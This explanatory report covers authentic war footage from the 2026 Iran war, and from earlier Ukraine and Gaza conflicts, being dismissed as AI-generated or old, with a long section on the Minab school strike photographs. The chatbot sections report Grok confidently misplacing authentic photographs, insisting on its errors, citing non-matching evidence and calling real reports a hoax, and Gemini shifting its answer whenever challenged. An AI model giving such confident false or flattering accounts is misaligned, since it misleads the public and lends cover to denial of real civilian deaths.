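# Real Footage Dismissed as AI-Generated in the 2026 Iran War

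## What is the claim that AI fakes made people doubt real war footage?

During the 2026 Iran war, social media users shared many AI-generated images and videos as if they were real footage of the fighting. Some users also claimed that real photographs and videos were AI-generated. Several researchers and journalists came to see these false accusations as the more serious harm, because they let people dismiss evidence of real deaths and damage.

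### The war and the view from outside

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel struck nuclear facilities, military sites and leaders across Iran. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states allied with the United States, and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire took effect on 8 April. On 17 June the American and Iranian governments signed a memorandum to end the war, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. In early December, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the first weeks. The United States said it was enforcing a naval blockade of Iranian ports.

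People outside Iran had few ways of seeing events for themselves. The Iranian government restricted internet access during the fighting. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told CBS that all countries do this in wartime, a claim that ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026), a bulletin of fact-checks on Iran, lists as misleading. The satellite company Planet Labs also lengthened its delay on images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. In the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, said such restrictions significantly delayed verification.

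This scarcity helps forgers, who have less genuine material to compete with, but hurts people who film real events, because fewer other recordings exist to back theirs up. SBS's *A massive reality check* gives an example from the Australian broadcaster's Persian service. Its journalist Niv Sadrolodabaee had heard from sources that guards were mistreating political prisoners, and then came across a video that fitted the story perfectly but was fake. It showed prisoners moving into Tehran's Evin prison.

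### How many fakes there were

The published figures on the volume of fakes count different things, and they are easy to confuse.

Thompson (2026) reported in *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, published in the New York Times on 13 March, that the newspaper had identified more than 110 unique AI-generated images and videos about the war from the previous two weeks. Each item counts once, however many people reposted it. The Saudi newspaper Okaz, relaying an analysis by the BBC's fact-checking unit BBC Verify, described a single video of missiles striking Tel Aviv that appeared in more than 300 posts, which users then shared tens of thousands of times. The figure of 110 is also a minimum, because it covers only what reporters found, and Thompson noted that people also shared the fakes in private messaging apps, where outsiders can't count them.

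Counts of views are much higher. Copeland reported in BBC Verify's *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech* that the AI-generated videos and fabricated satellite images in its analysis had hundreds of millions of views combined. On 11 March, Dale (2026) reported in CNN's *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* that the fakes experts had identified by then had tens of millions of views. A single post could account for a good part of such a total. Al-Monitor (2026) described a video that had passed 12 million views by the time X attached a Community Note, a correction that users write and rate, a few hours after it was posted. None of these numbers measures how many people were deceived, because a view is counted whether or not the viewer believed the clip.

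The 145 million views reported in Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) are better read as the reach of many kinds of pro-Iran posts than as views of AI fakes. Cyabra, an Israeli company that analyses online influence campaigns, examined X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from 28 February to 7 March and found more than 37,000 posts promoting Iran's version of the war. The report's summary calls these posts AI-generated or manipulated, but elsewhere the report describes them only as content that promotes Iran's narrative. Ordinary sympathisers would also use the hashtags it lists, such as #prayforiran. Cyabra attributed just over 18 million of the potential views, about an eighth of the total, to fake accounts.

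The fact-checking team of the Indian news site The Quint reviewed its own work on the war's 26th day. Nearly 50 percent of the claims it had checked came with AI-made visuals, according to *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare*. Iran International reported on a study of fact-checks from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, in which AI accounted for 17 percent of the false videos. The two samples differ in country, language and method, so the gap between them is only a rough sign of growth. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and striking AI videos are likely to attract their attention.

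Other observers nonetheless saw the same trend. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said on 4 March that the war "might have already broken the record" for viral AI-generated material in a conflict, according to *AI on the frontlines*, an article from the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters. *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that such material made up only a small fraction of the misleading content early in the Israel-Hamas war of 2023. It found a surge in 2026, though notes mentioning AI were still a small minority of the notes users wrote on X.

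### Four kinds of picture, two kinds of mistake

"Fake" is too imprecise a word for what circulated. Authentic footage is photos or video recorded by a camera at the event they purport to show. AI-generated images and videos come from a generative model instead of a camera. Dale lists videos that purport to show Iranian troops holding American special forces at gunpoint and a downed American plane being paraded through Tehran.

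Miscaptioned footage is real but shows a different place, time or event from the one in its caption. The British fact-checkers at Full Fact found that a clip said to show explosions in Tel Aviv shows a 2015 warehouse fire in China. People had already miscaptioned the clip in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and passed it off as Tel Aviv in October 2024.

An AI-enhanced image is a real photograph that someone has sharpened, enlarged or retouched with AI software. The software estimates missing detail, so the result can contain a face or a piece of wreckage that the camera never captured. A viewer may notice traces of AI in such a picture and wrongly conclude that the event never happened.

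Some items are part real and part AI-generated, so whether they are "AI" depends on which part is meant. Benjamin Netanyahu's official account posted a 72-second video in which the Israeli prime minister appeared to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. Fact-checkers at Spain's public broadcaster found that the picture was real and the voice was AI-generated, according to an EBU summary of their work.

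According to the EBU, by the fifth day of the war it was common for viewers both to believe fakes and to reject real images. Fake videos showed the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire, and Donald Trump said he had called his generals to find out whether they were real (Ward, 2026, *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war*). The American fact-checkers at PolitiFact also warned readers about posts that falsely alleged the use of AI, including an accusation against the New York Times.

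Not every refusal to accept real footage is an effect of AI, since people can also reject it on other grounds. Some X users dismissed a genuine photograph of the bombed school in Minab as an old picture from Kabul. After the American military released footage on 1 March of strikes on Iranian warplanes, pro-Iran accounts circulated videos claiming that the aircraft were decoys painted on the tarmac, according to Cyabra. Those accounts did not dispute that the recording was real, only what it showed.

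Becoming warier can make people believe fewer fakes but reject more real footage. Suppose a person scrolls past 100 clips, of which 80 are authentic and 20 are AI-generated. Believing every clip would produce 20 mistakes, and rejecting every clip would produce 80. If a viewer who believes everything reads a few articles about deepfakes and becomes warier, they might reject 10 of the fakes but also 15 of the real clips. Their total mistakes would then rise from 20 to 25. General suspicion reduces total mistakes only if fakes are very common or the viewer can tell them apart from real footage.

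### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*, which appeared in the California Law Review in 2019. Deepfakes are realistic audio or video, produced by machine learning, of people saying or doing things they never said or did. Most of the article concerns the harm they cause to the people depicted and to public life. The liar's dividend is a further effect that does not require a fake. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a person incriminated by a genuine recording can call it fake, and escapes the consequences because some people believe the denial. Chesney and Citron also pointed out that the better educators warn the public about deepfakes, the more plausible this excuse becomes.

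Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation at Northwestern University in Qatar, told Ward during the war that looking real is no longer enough to show that footage is real, and that people should treat dramatic footage as sceptically as any unverified claim. This is sensible advice for someone about to share a video of a burning aircraft carrier, but people can also use it to discredit a genuine video of a bombed building.

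Commentators on the Iran war often gave the term a wider meaning. Mahsa Alimardani, an Iranian researcher at the human rights organisation WITNESS, told the Reuters Institute that synthetic media gives people, "especially bad actors", a rhetorical tool to dismiss real evidence. Her definition covers anyone who uses that tool, while the original account describes a liar who knows the recording is real and profits from denying it.

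People say "this is AI" about real footage for different reasons. An official who ordered a strike and calls footage of it fake is lying. A viewer who has fallen for two fake videos that week and then doubts a real one is making an honest mistake. A large group in between repeats the accusation because it suits their side, and never checks it. These cases are hard to tell apart from the outside, and the best evidence is usually circumstantial: whether the speaker was in a position to know the truth, and whether they withdrew the accusation after someone authenticated the footage.

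Sincere doubt and false denial also call for different answers. Matching the location to a satellite picture may persuade someone who sincerely doubts the footage, but someone lying about it already knows where it was filmed. The two are still connected, because a false denial only works if some of the people who hear it are sincerely unsure.

### The argument in Mother Jones

In the first days of the war, a short article in the American magazine Mother Jones (2026) argued that when convincing fakes are common enough, people start doubting everything, including authentic footage. It called this "the environment we're now operating in." The article cites Jeremy Carrasco, whom it describes as an expert on AI content. He finds the fakes concerning, but thinks their volume does deeper harm to people's relationship with real video. Most of the article is about fakes that people believed, and it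 criticises Grok, the chatbot built into X, for identifying AI-generated videos as real.

Carrasco very probably gave his view before the war, because the Mother Jones article was written just after the weekend of 28 February and says the magazine's Arianna Coghill interviewed him "last month". He was describing this kind of scenario in general terms. Mother Jones applied his view to Iran but named no real war footage that anyone had dismissed. The passage is a reasonable prediction from someone who knows the subject, but it doesn't report what viewers of this war did.

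Alimardani later made a version of the claim based on specific cases. She spoke of a structural collapse of trust in authentic documentation, and cited opposition media and diaspora accounts that had dismissed verified pictures from Minab because the lighting looked too good. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch was more measured, telling the Reuters Institute that deepfakes had not fundamentally changed how his investigators work, but that they slow them down and make "people question everything".

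### Three claims to test

Statements like these run together three claims that call for different evidence.

The most modest version of the claim is that people dismissed real footage as AI-generated. One case is enough to establish this if it includes the accusation in the accuser's own words and independent proof that the footage is authentic, such as a match with satellite images or with other recordings of the same event. A collection of cases can also show who made the accusations and on what grounds, but not how common they were, because fact-checkers see only the cases that spread.

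A stronger claim is that someone benefited when real footage was called fake. Almost any war picture has a government or movement that would like it to be false, so naming one is not enough. The accusation must have helped that party by persuading an audience, delaying an inquiry, or easing pressure on an official to answer. Calling this a liar's dividend in Chesney and Citron's sense also requires showing that the accuser knew the footage was real. Brookings said only that the dividend was likely a factor in disputes over AI on X.

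The strongest claim is that trust in real footage fell overall. Testing it would require measuring how readily people accepted authentic images before and during the war, or comparing people who had seen many fakes with similar people who had seen few. Individual cases and figures on the volume of fakes can't settle it. The study would have to show viewers both real and fake images, because people who have become better at spotting fakes will also report trusting less of what they see online. Carrasco's word "deeper" also implies that disbelief does more harm than deception, and testing that would require measuring both harms.

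## Had real war footage been called fake before 2026?

People called genuine war footage fake during the Ukraine war in 2022, the Gaza war from 2023 and the Israel-Iran war of June 2025. Some of these accusations were made when AI fakes were rare and mostly crude, so the large number of fakes in 2026 can't be the only reason people reject real footage.

### Ukraine, 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian government warned that Russia might release a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering. In March 2022 hackers put such a video on a Ukrainian news site. It was crude, and Zelensky quickly exposed it. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2023) studied how Twitter users talked about deepfakes during the first seven months of 2022.

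They collected 4,869 tweets that contained the word "deepfake" together with "Zelensky", "Ukraine" or "Putin". After removing duplicates, bare headlines and tweets in most other languages, they analysed 1,231 tweets in English, German and French. Users called real media fake in 60 of these and correctly identified a deepfake in only 11. In 85 tweets, fear of deepfakes had weakened the user's trust in footage from the war.

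Little of the disputed material showed fighting. Many accusations concerned a video of Vladimir Putin in which his hand seems to pass through a microphone. The effect was a flaw in the video, but users took it as proof that Putin was ill or in hiding. Twomey and colleagues found only two tweets that dismissed real war footage as deepfaked. They had restricted their handling of combat footage, so they drew no conclusion about how common such tweets were.

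The sample also leaves out anyone who fell for a deepfake, because a person who thinks a video is real doesn't call it a deepfake. The 60 false accusations therefore don't show that disbelief was more common than deception. The researchers also didn't measure anyone's trust before and after they saw fakes.

They did find some support for Chesney and Citron's prediction that warnings would make false denials more plausible. The Ukrainian government had published a computer-generated video of Paris under bombardment to show other Europeans what an attack on their cities would look like. Some users responded that a government able to make such a video could have faked its other evidence.

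### Gaza, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, days after Hamas attacked Israel, Benjamin Netanyahu posted photographs on X that he said showed babies Hamas had murdered and burned. Someone ran one, of a charred body, through a free AI detector called AI or Not, which labelled it AI-generated. A post with a screenshot of that result had more than 21 million views before it came down, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023). The company behind the detector later changed the result to "inconclusive", because compression had degraded the image and someone had obscured identifying details. The detector also gave opposite answers for two copies of the photograph, according to ADL, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism.

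404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* reported that Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, saw no sign of AI in the picture. His finding doesn't establish who the victim was or how they died. Many viewers had a reason to be suspicious, because Israel and President Biden had just said that Hamas beheaded 40 babies. No public evidence had appeared for that claim, and the White House then withdrew it.

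Poynter (2023), an American journalism institute, reported that AI fakes were still rare and that most of what fact-checkers debunked was real footage from other places or earlier years. It also described a Community Note that wrongly called a graphic war image AI-generated and later disappeared. Other users claimed that a news conference by the director of a bombed Gaza hospital was AI-generated, but The New York Times pointed out that several sources had filmed it from different angles.

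The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, assessed 1,200 posts from 2023 and 2024 that mentioned both AI and the Gaza war. In its October sample, 62 percent of the posts about a specific authentic image or video falsely called it AI-generated, according to ISD's *How The Specter of AI Has Distracted from The Reality* (2024). The share of all viewers who thought the footage was AI-generated was probably far lower, because people who believe an image or video is real rarely have reason to mention AI.

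In April 2024 someone altered a real photograph so that others could call it fake. The original shows an injured man in a wheelchair at Al Shifa hospital in Gaza City, and the altered version gives him a third leg. Extra limbs are a well-known flaw of AI images, and Israeli and pro-Israel accounts shared the picture as proof of "Pallywood", the claim that Palestinians stage their suffering for the camera. Shah (2024), in *Viral photo of injured 'three-legged' Gazan man is edited*, found the same man with two legs in an Al Jazeera video. In *Israeli accounts share the image of a manipulated victim*, the Palestinian fact-checking group Tahaqaq traced the photograph to Mahmoud Shalha, who took it on 1 April.

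One doctored picture cast doubt on many real ones, but sources disagree about how the forger added the leg. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes it as an AI manipulation, while Shah attributes it to digital editing and says the image was not AI-generated.

In May 2025, Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old who had fled his home in northern Gaza, posted a photograph of himself and asked for money to feed his family. A pseudonymous user of the social network Bluesky, Rev. Howard Arson, noticed the words "pealistic" and "spfcation" on his blanket and concluded that an image generator had garbled "realistic" and "specification". To prove that he existed, Ismail posted more photographs and a video of the blanket, which his mother had bought at a local market before the war, but the accusations continued.

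Gizmodo's *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* describes how its reporter settled the matter. Ismail showed his identity card, walked around his room on a video call and pointed the camera out of the window. The fundraising site GoFundMe had also verified his campaign. Arson deleted the accusation but told Gizmodo that he was still very sceptical.

Arson had already been wrong about a similar picture, of a Gazan woman whose sandals had the words "HAPPY LUCKY rlorE DNUI" on them. He later found the same sandals in a Libyan shop's advertisement from June 2022, before AI image generators became widely available. Garbled English is common on cheap goods as well as in AI images, so it's weak evidence that a picture is fake.

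Later that month, the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF) distributed a video of a masked man making a heart sign in front of Palestinians waiting for food at an aid site in Rafah. GHF ran the site with American and Israeli backing. Users called the video AI-generated. NBC News (2025) matched its light poles and fences to satellite images and Israeli drone footage of the site. Farid, whose company GetReal worked on the analysis, saw no obvious signs of AI. He noted the details stayed consistent as the camera panned back and forth, which was difficult for video generators. The location match is the stronger evidence, because a good enough fake might also show no obvious signs of AI.

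Alimardani and Rigot regard the video as propaganda meant to suggest that Palestinians welcomed the GHF. They argue that the people who called it fake were right to distrust the GHF, but that the footage was real, though misleadingly framed.

### The twelve-day war of June 2025

After Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, users dismissed real photographs as fake, according to Factnameh's *The First AI War*, which the European Digital Media Observatory published. Some users said a photograph of a corpse in the rubble came from Syria, but it came from Tehran. The staff of Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, had expected the usual old photographs with false captions but found none. People in Tehran were posting plenty of genuine footage.

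A shortage of footage can't explain these first dismissals, because the near-total internet blackout came several days later.

AI-generated images spread after Iran retaliated, and Iranian state media published some of them. State television showed pictures of Israeli F-35 fighter jets that Iran had supposedly shot down, and did not withdraw the claim until 10 July. A week earlier, it had aired important evidence about civilian deaths.

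The 12-second video appears to come from a traffic camera near Tajrish Square in Tehran and shows a strike on 15 June. One blast hits a building, and about a second later another throws cars into the air at a busy junction. Iran reported 18 deaths and called the footage clear evidence of a war crime, according to The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025). Sinaiee (2025) reported in *New Tehran blast video emphasizes Israeli war's civilian toll* that some activists and social media users called it AI-generated or manipulated. Factnameh says many people dismissed it as AI and regime propaganda.

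BBC Persian (2025) confirmed the video by comparing it with images taken just after the attack and during repairs days later. Factnameh also judged it genuine. Alimardani and Gregory (2025), in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, discuss what appears to be the same recording, although they date its circulation to the day of the strike. Some of the detection tools used by WITNESS's group of deepfake specialists detected evidence of AI in the clip, but BBC Verify and Farid found no conclusive signs of fakery.

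The comparison with the aftermath deserves more weight than the software's results, because the clip was a recording of a screen and had no metadata. The comparison shows that the explosions and damage were real, but it can't entirely rule out that someone recreated the moment of impact from pictures of the aftermath. Alimardani and Gregory left the case unresolved.

Some Iranians also doubted reports of civilian deaths, with or without a picture to dispute. Alimardani and Rigot write that parts of the population assumed the government was exaggerating or inventing the death toll until they saw the effects of the strikes themselves. The government does not seem to have inflated the toll. Sinaiee writes that Iran's health ministry reported 610 deaths, while the American-based human rights group HRANA counted 1,190, including soldiers.

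A resident of the Sattar Khan neighbourhood in Tehran told WITNESS that Israel had "nothing to do with us". Days earlier, an Israeli strike had killed the 23-year-old poet Parnia Abbasi and her family in the same neighbourhood. Alimardani and Gregory attribute his false sense of safety partly to state news playing down the damage and partly to Israeli claims of precision strikes. His case is therefore poor evidence that people thought the government was exaggerating, but it shows how someone can misjudge a nearby danger without seeing any AI images.

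### Distrust of the source came first

In most of these cases, people had reasons to distrust whoever published the footage before they looked for flaws in it. The best evidence is ISD's finding that, among posts that discussed AI without mentioning a particular picture, 52.9 percent claimed that all or most material from some group or viewpoint was AI-generated. A visual flaw can't have persuaded people who weren't discussing any particular picture. Both sides made these accusations. One user dismissed real footage of casualties in a Gaza refugee camp as probably AI, and others said the same about evidence of the Hamas attack on 7 October.

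The distrust often had a basis. Iranian television had shown fake pictures of downed jets, and Israel's foreign minister posted a clip of a precise strike on the gates of Evin prison that forensic analysis suggests was AI-generated. Such a record is a good reason to check the next video from the same source, but it doesn't show that that video is fake.

Arson's accusation against Ismail fits this pattern less well. Arson accepted that people in Gaza were starving, and he worried mainly about scams. He told Gizmodo that people who see a lot of synthetic material may start to assume that half of everything is synthetic, and that he had possibly made this mistake himself. Carrasco feared a similar effect.

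### Chatbots as fact-checkers

In 2023, someone who doubted a picture had to find an AI detector and upload it. Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok in a reply and get a public answer under the disputed post. Researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab analysed more than 100,000 posts from the first three days of the June 2025 war that asked Grok about the conflict, according to NPR's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025). Grok gave contradictory answers about one AI-generated video of a bombed airport, sometimes minutes apart.

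Chatbots also led people to doubt real pictures. That same month, ChatGPT labeled a photograph of National Guard members sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles as fake, and critics accused California's governor of spreading a fabrication. Farid's team authenticated the photograph.

In late July 2025, a photograph of a girl begging for food in Gaza spread on X, and a user asked Grok to verify it. Grok replied that it showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq on 10 August 2014. DW's *Fact check* (2025) used a reverse image search to trace the picture to Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press (AP), who took it in Gaza City on 26 July. Another AP picture shows the girl from a different angle. Many users had already repeated Grok's answer, and some used it to argue that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported.

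Grok had called the picture miscaptioned, not AI-generated, but people still dismissed a real image of suffering. It also wrongly placed a photograph of a malnourished two-year-old, Yazan Abu Ful, in Yemen in 2016. AFP (2025) reported that Grok placed a photograph of nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in Yemen too, acknowledged the error after users challenged it, and then repeated the false claim the next day.

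In this case, even a user with no opinion of the photographer could ask a sincere question and get a confident false answer. People who already wanted to dismiss the picture could then quote that answer.

By 2026 more people were turning first to chatbots for information, which were built into search results as well as X, and image and video generators had improved dramatically, according to Brookings. Viewers had mocked the fake Zelensky of 2022 for its poor quality. Three years later, Google's Veo 3 could produce realistic video with matching sound, which made it plausible to call almost any clip AI-generated. Accusers had also found more elaborate ways to support the claim. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* reports that they used coloured "heatmaps" to discredit authentic photographs after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March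 2026.

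## What happened to the photographs of the school strike in Minab?

On the first day of the war, an American strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Within days, people were dismissing authentic pictures of the aftermath. Some called them AI-generated, and others said they showed graves in Indonesia or older attacks on schools in Pakistan and Afghanistan. AI-generated pictures of the event also circulated, and an Iranian embassy posted one.

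### The strike

The school shared a walled compound with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that protects Iran's ruling system. The authorities fenced off a building that had belonged to the base and turned it into the school more than a decade ago, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Satellite images show a football pitch in the playground by 2017 and walls painted pink and blue by 2018, as Samaneh Moafi of the research group Forensic Architecture explained in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be "AI"*. An image from 1 December 2025 in Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) shows people in front of the building.

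On the morning of 28 February, after bombs began falling on Tehran, teachers called parents and asked them to collect their children. Forensic Architecture puts the start of the attack at about 11:20. The first missile landed 130 metres from the school, and another hit the school ten seconds later. A second wave of strikes came while families and rescuers were still at the site.

The death tolls differ partly because rescuers kept finding bodies. The Red Crescent reported 108 deaths on the day of the strike and 153 the next day, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Bombing of an Iranian School*. By 4 March, the figure was about 150 in a UN report and at least 165 in Iranian state media, DW reported. State media then settled on 168, though some reports give higher Iranian figures. The explosions left many remains unrecognisable. One mother told Sky News that a month passed before anyone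 found her son, Mohammad Taha.

The most reliable count comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, because it is based on named victims. Airwars identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff. It puts the full toll between 157 and 168. CNN cited Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults died, but most other reports give 168 as the total including adults.

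The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but much of the evidence against it comes from its own officials. Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States had hit the school, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. On 11 March, the New York Times reported that a military investigation had reached the same preliminary conclusion. Human Rights Watch responded in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated targeting data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

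An American official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed targets did not know. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, Bloomberg in September described an unreleased Pentagon review that also blamed staff cuts and overreliance on an AI targeting system. The Pentagon said only that the incident was still under investigation.

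### The photograph of the graves

On 2 March, the Iranian government released an aerial photograph of rows of small graves being dug in bare earth. Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, posted it on X and wrote that the graves were for "more than 160 innocent young girls". Reuters published the picture the same day and credited the government's foreign media department. The Associated Press also distributed it and, according to the caption in Frankel's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), did not alter it.

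Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called the photograph AI-generated, according to Alimardani and Rigot. It is unclear how many people saw those posts. Another accusation did not involve AI. After a spokesperson for India's opposition Congress party shared the photograph, Shashank Shekhar Jha, a lawyer and supporter of the ruling BJP, replied that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking outlet, found that his post had more than 600,000 views and 3,000 reshares. The next day, Jha made the same claim about a different photograph of the site.

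The two accusations contradict each other, because an AI-generated picture can't also be an old photograph of Indonesia, but either one is enough for a viewer who wants a reason to ignore the graves.

Factnameh reported in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* that Grok also made the Indonesian claim, placing the photograph in Jakarta, but gave other users a different explanation. Whether Jha got the idea from Grok is unknown. Google's chatbot Gemini placed the graves in Turkey in 2023. Tess McClure reported in the Guardian on 17 March that Gemini gave a different answer each time the newspaper objected.

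Gemini's willingness to change its answer did not help the user. Its answers were wrong, and someone who didn't already know the picture came from Minab would have been left with several confidently stated locations and no way to choose between them.

Journalists established the location by comparing the photograph with satellite images, pictures from other angles and video. Alt News, for example, ran a reverse image search, which led to Araghchi's post and to the Reuters copy with its date and credit. Its staff then found four more photographs of the site on the account of Iran's embassy in India, and matched the surroundings in one of them to the cemetery in Minab on Google Maps. State media also circulated drone footage of workers digging the graves. In May, the Getty photographer Majid Saeedi photographed mourners at the cemetery, and one of his pictures accompanies Cohen's article.

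The match shows where the graves are, but not how many people are buried in them. Araghchi's caption referred to more than 160 girls, which was inaccurate. Airwars identified 123 children, and the dead included boys and adults. A viewer would have been right to reject his figure, but the photograph was authentic.

### The pictures of the ruined school

People also dismissed images of the school building itself, mostly by claiming they were real but old. One widely shared video showed crowds, smoke and rubble, with a caption saying 51 children had died. X users asked Grok where and when it was filmed, and *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) records three incompatible answers from Grok.

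Grok first said that the video came from Peshawar in Pakistan, where the Taliban killed more than 140 people at a school in December 2014. When asked for proof, it linked to an NBC News report whose footage looked nothing like the video. When a user pointed this out, Grok replied that the two were identical, down to a silver car. It told other users that the video showed the aftermath of a 2021 attack on a girls' school in Kabul. Later, it correctly told some users that the pictures came from Minab. When accused of lying, it said it was "just updating on verification."

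The correct location had been public since 28 February, the day of the strike, when investigative reporter Nilo Tabrizy matched the building to a site in Minab and posted its coordinates. Grok was still giving the location as Kabul on 1 March. According to one reply, only Iranian state media had reported the attack and independent verification was not possible. That was a fair reason for caution on the first day, since foreign journalists could not reach the site, but it was not evidence that the video was filmed in Kabul.

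After Spain's public broadcaster, RTVE, published an authentic image of the destroyed school, users in Spain accused it and other outlets of publishing a fake. They cited Grok, which wrongly said that the picture came from the 2021 attack in Kabul. RTVE's fact-checkers, quoted by the EBU, said Grok "insisted on its mistake" for hours and called the media reports a hoax. It also accepted messages from disinformation accounts that offered no evidence.

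The Spanish news agency EFE had the same problem with a video of the school. A column in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) complained that Grok's false verification kept spreading while the correction did not go viral. When EFE's professional committee protested, it received many insults. In Germany, the public broadcaster ZDF was accused of showing footage of the 2014 Peshawar attack in its report on Minab. The fact-checking organisation Correctiv (2026) found that Grok was wrong and the footage was authentic.

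Most of these accusations, like those about the Gaza photographs of 2025, were that the footage was old. AI contributed to them mainly by giving a wrong answer that users treated as a fact-check.

Others questioned the reported deaths without disputing any photograph. Many social media users doubted that so many children would be at school on a Saturday, according to the EBU, but Saturday is a school day in Iran. Other posts claimed that Iran had confessed to the strike. *Iran has not claimed responsibility for deadly strike on girls' school* (Ramirez Uribe, 2026) found no such confession and noted that Iranian officials had blamed the United States and Israel.

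### The missile and its fragments

On 7 March, Donald Trump denied that the United States had hit the school. "From what I've seen, that was done by Iran," he told reporters, according to Q Radio's *New evidence challenges Trump claim about deadly girls school strike*. The next day, Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency, published a seven-second video of a missile falling on the compound.

Trevor Ball of the open-source investigation group Bellingcat matched the video to a site near the school and identified the weapon as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, according to The Times of Israel's *New clip further implicates US in deadly strike on Iran girls' school*. The Associated Press and Sky News also confirmed the location. The Washington Post checked the footage with eight munitions experts, according to The Online Citizen's *US Tomahawk missile linked to Iran school strike* (2026).

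GBH's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) explains that the missile in the video hits another building in the compound, probably a clinic, and that smoke is already rising from the direction of the school. Mehr's caption called this the moment of the strike on the school, which the video does not show. The video is strong evidence that American missiles hit the compound that day. The claim that one also hit the school is an inference, though a well-supported one.

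People who wanted to blame Iran mostly accepted that the video was real but disputed what kind of missile it showed. One X post, recorded in *El misil que cayó en una escuela de niñas en Irán* by the Spanish fact-checking site Maldita.es, claimed to prove that Iran had fired the missile and that it was a Kh-55, a Soviet-designed cruise missile. Trump said that Iran has its own Tomahawks, which PolitiFact's *Trump says Iran has Tomahawks* calls unproven. Others shared a photograph that supposedly showed an Iranian missile crashing in Minab. Thai PBS's *Images of alleged IRGC missile on Minab's school* found that the photograph shows snowy mountains and a dental clinic in Zanjan, more than 1,300 km from Minab.

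The clearest accusation of AI generation concerned a different set of pictures, which showed missile fragments near the school. Iran's state broadcaster had published them, and the New York Times found that the fragments carried a US Defense Department code, according to PolitiFact. On 14 July, the Fox News journalist Trey Yingst mentioned such images to Trump and asked whether old intelligence or a mistake could have led to the strike. Trump said it could, but added that "it's also possible that those images that you have are AI generated." He offered no evidence, and also said he did not think there could be a conclusive report. Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) contains the full exchange.

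The case against the United States did not depend on Iranian state television's pictures of fragments. Those pictures alone deserve some suspicion, because the broadcaster had shown fake images of downed Israeli jets a year earlier and real debris can be moved. But by July, several organisations had verified the missile video, and the US military's own assessment had pointed to an American strike for more than four months. Moafi, asked about Trump's remark, said that a Tomahawk is visible in the second wave of strikes and that only the United States had that missile in this war.

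Trump raised the possibility that the images were fake, without claiming that they were or identifying which ones he meant. This makes his remark hard to refute, even though experts can show that a particular photograph is authentic.

### Real fakes of the same event

On 27 February, the day before the strike, an AI-generated image circulated suggesting that an elementary school in Isfahan housed military equipment. The image still had Google's Gemini watermark, and both the school and fact-checkers confirmed that it was fabricated. The Atlantic's *The Fog of AI* argues that it primed people to see the Minab school as a legitimate military target when missiles hit it.

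That may have happened to some viewers, but the timing alone can't show it. The Minab school also stood beside a real Revolutionary Guard base, so people had a simpler reason to think of it as a military site.

The fakes that followed the strike were mostly sympathetic to the victims. One widely shared image appears to show parents leaning over their children's shrouded bodies, and the British MP Zarah Sultana was among those who posted it. Siwei Lyu, an expert in media forensics at the University at Buffalo, told Full Fact that it was AI-generated. Several shrouds have the same portrait, other portraits are featureless smears, and bodies further back have more portraits on them. The account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact found said it had shared the picture "symbolically to reflect the scale of the tragedy".

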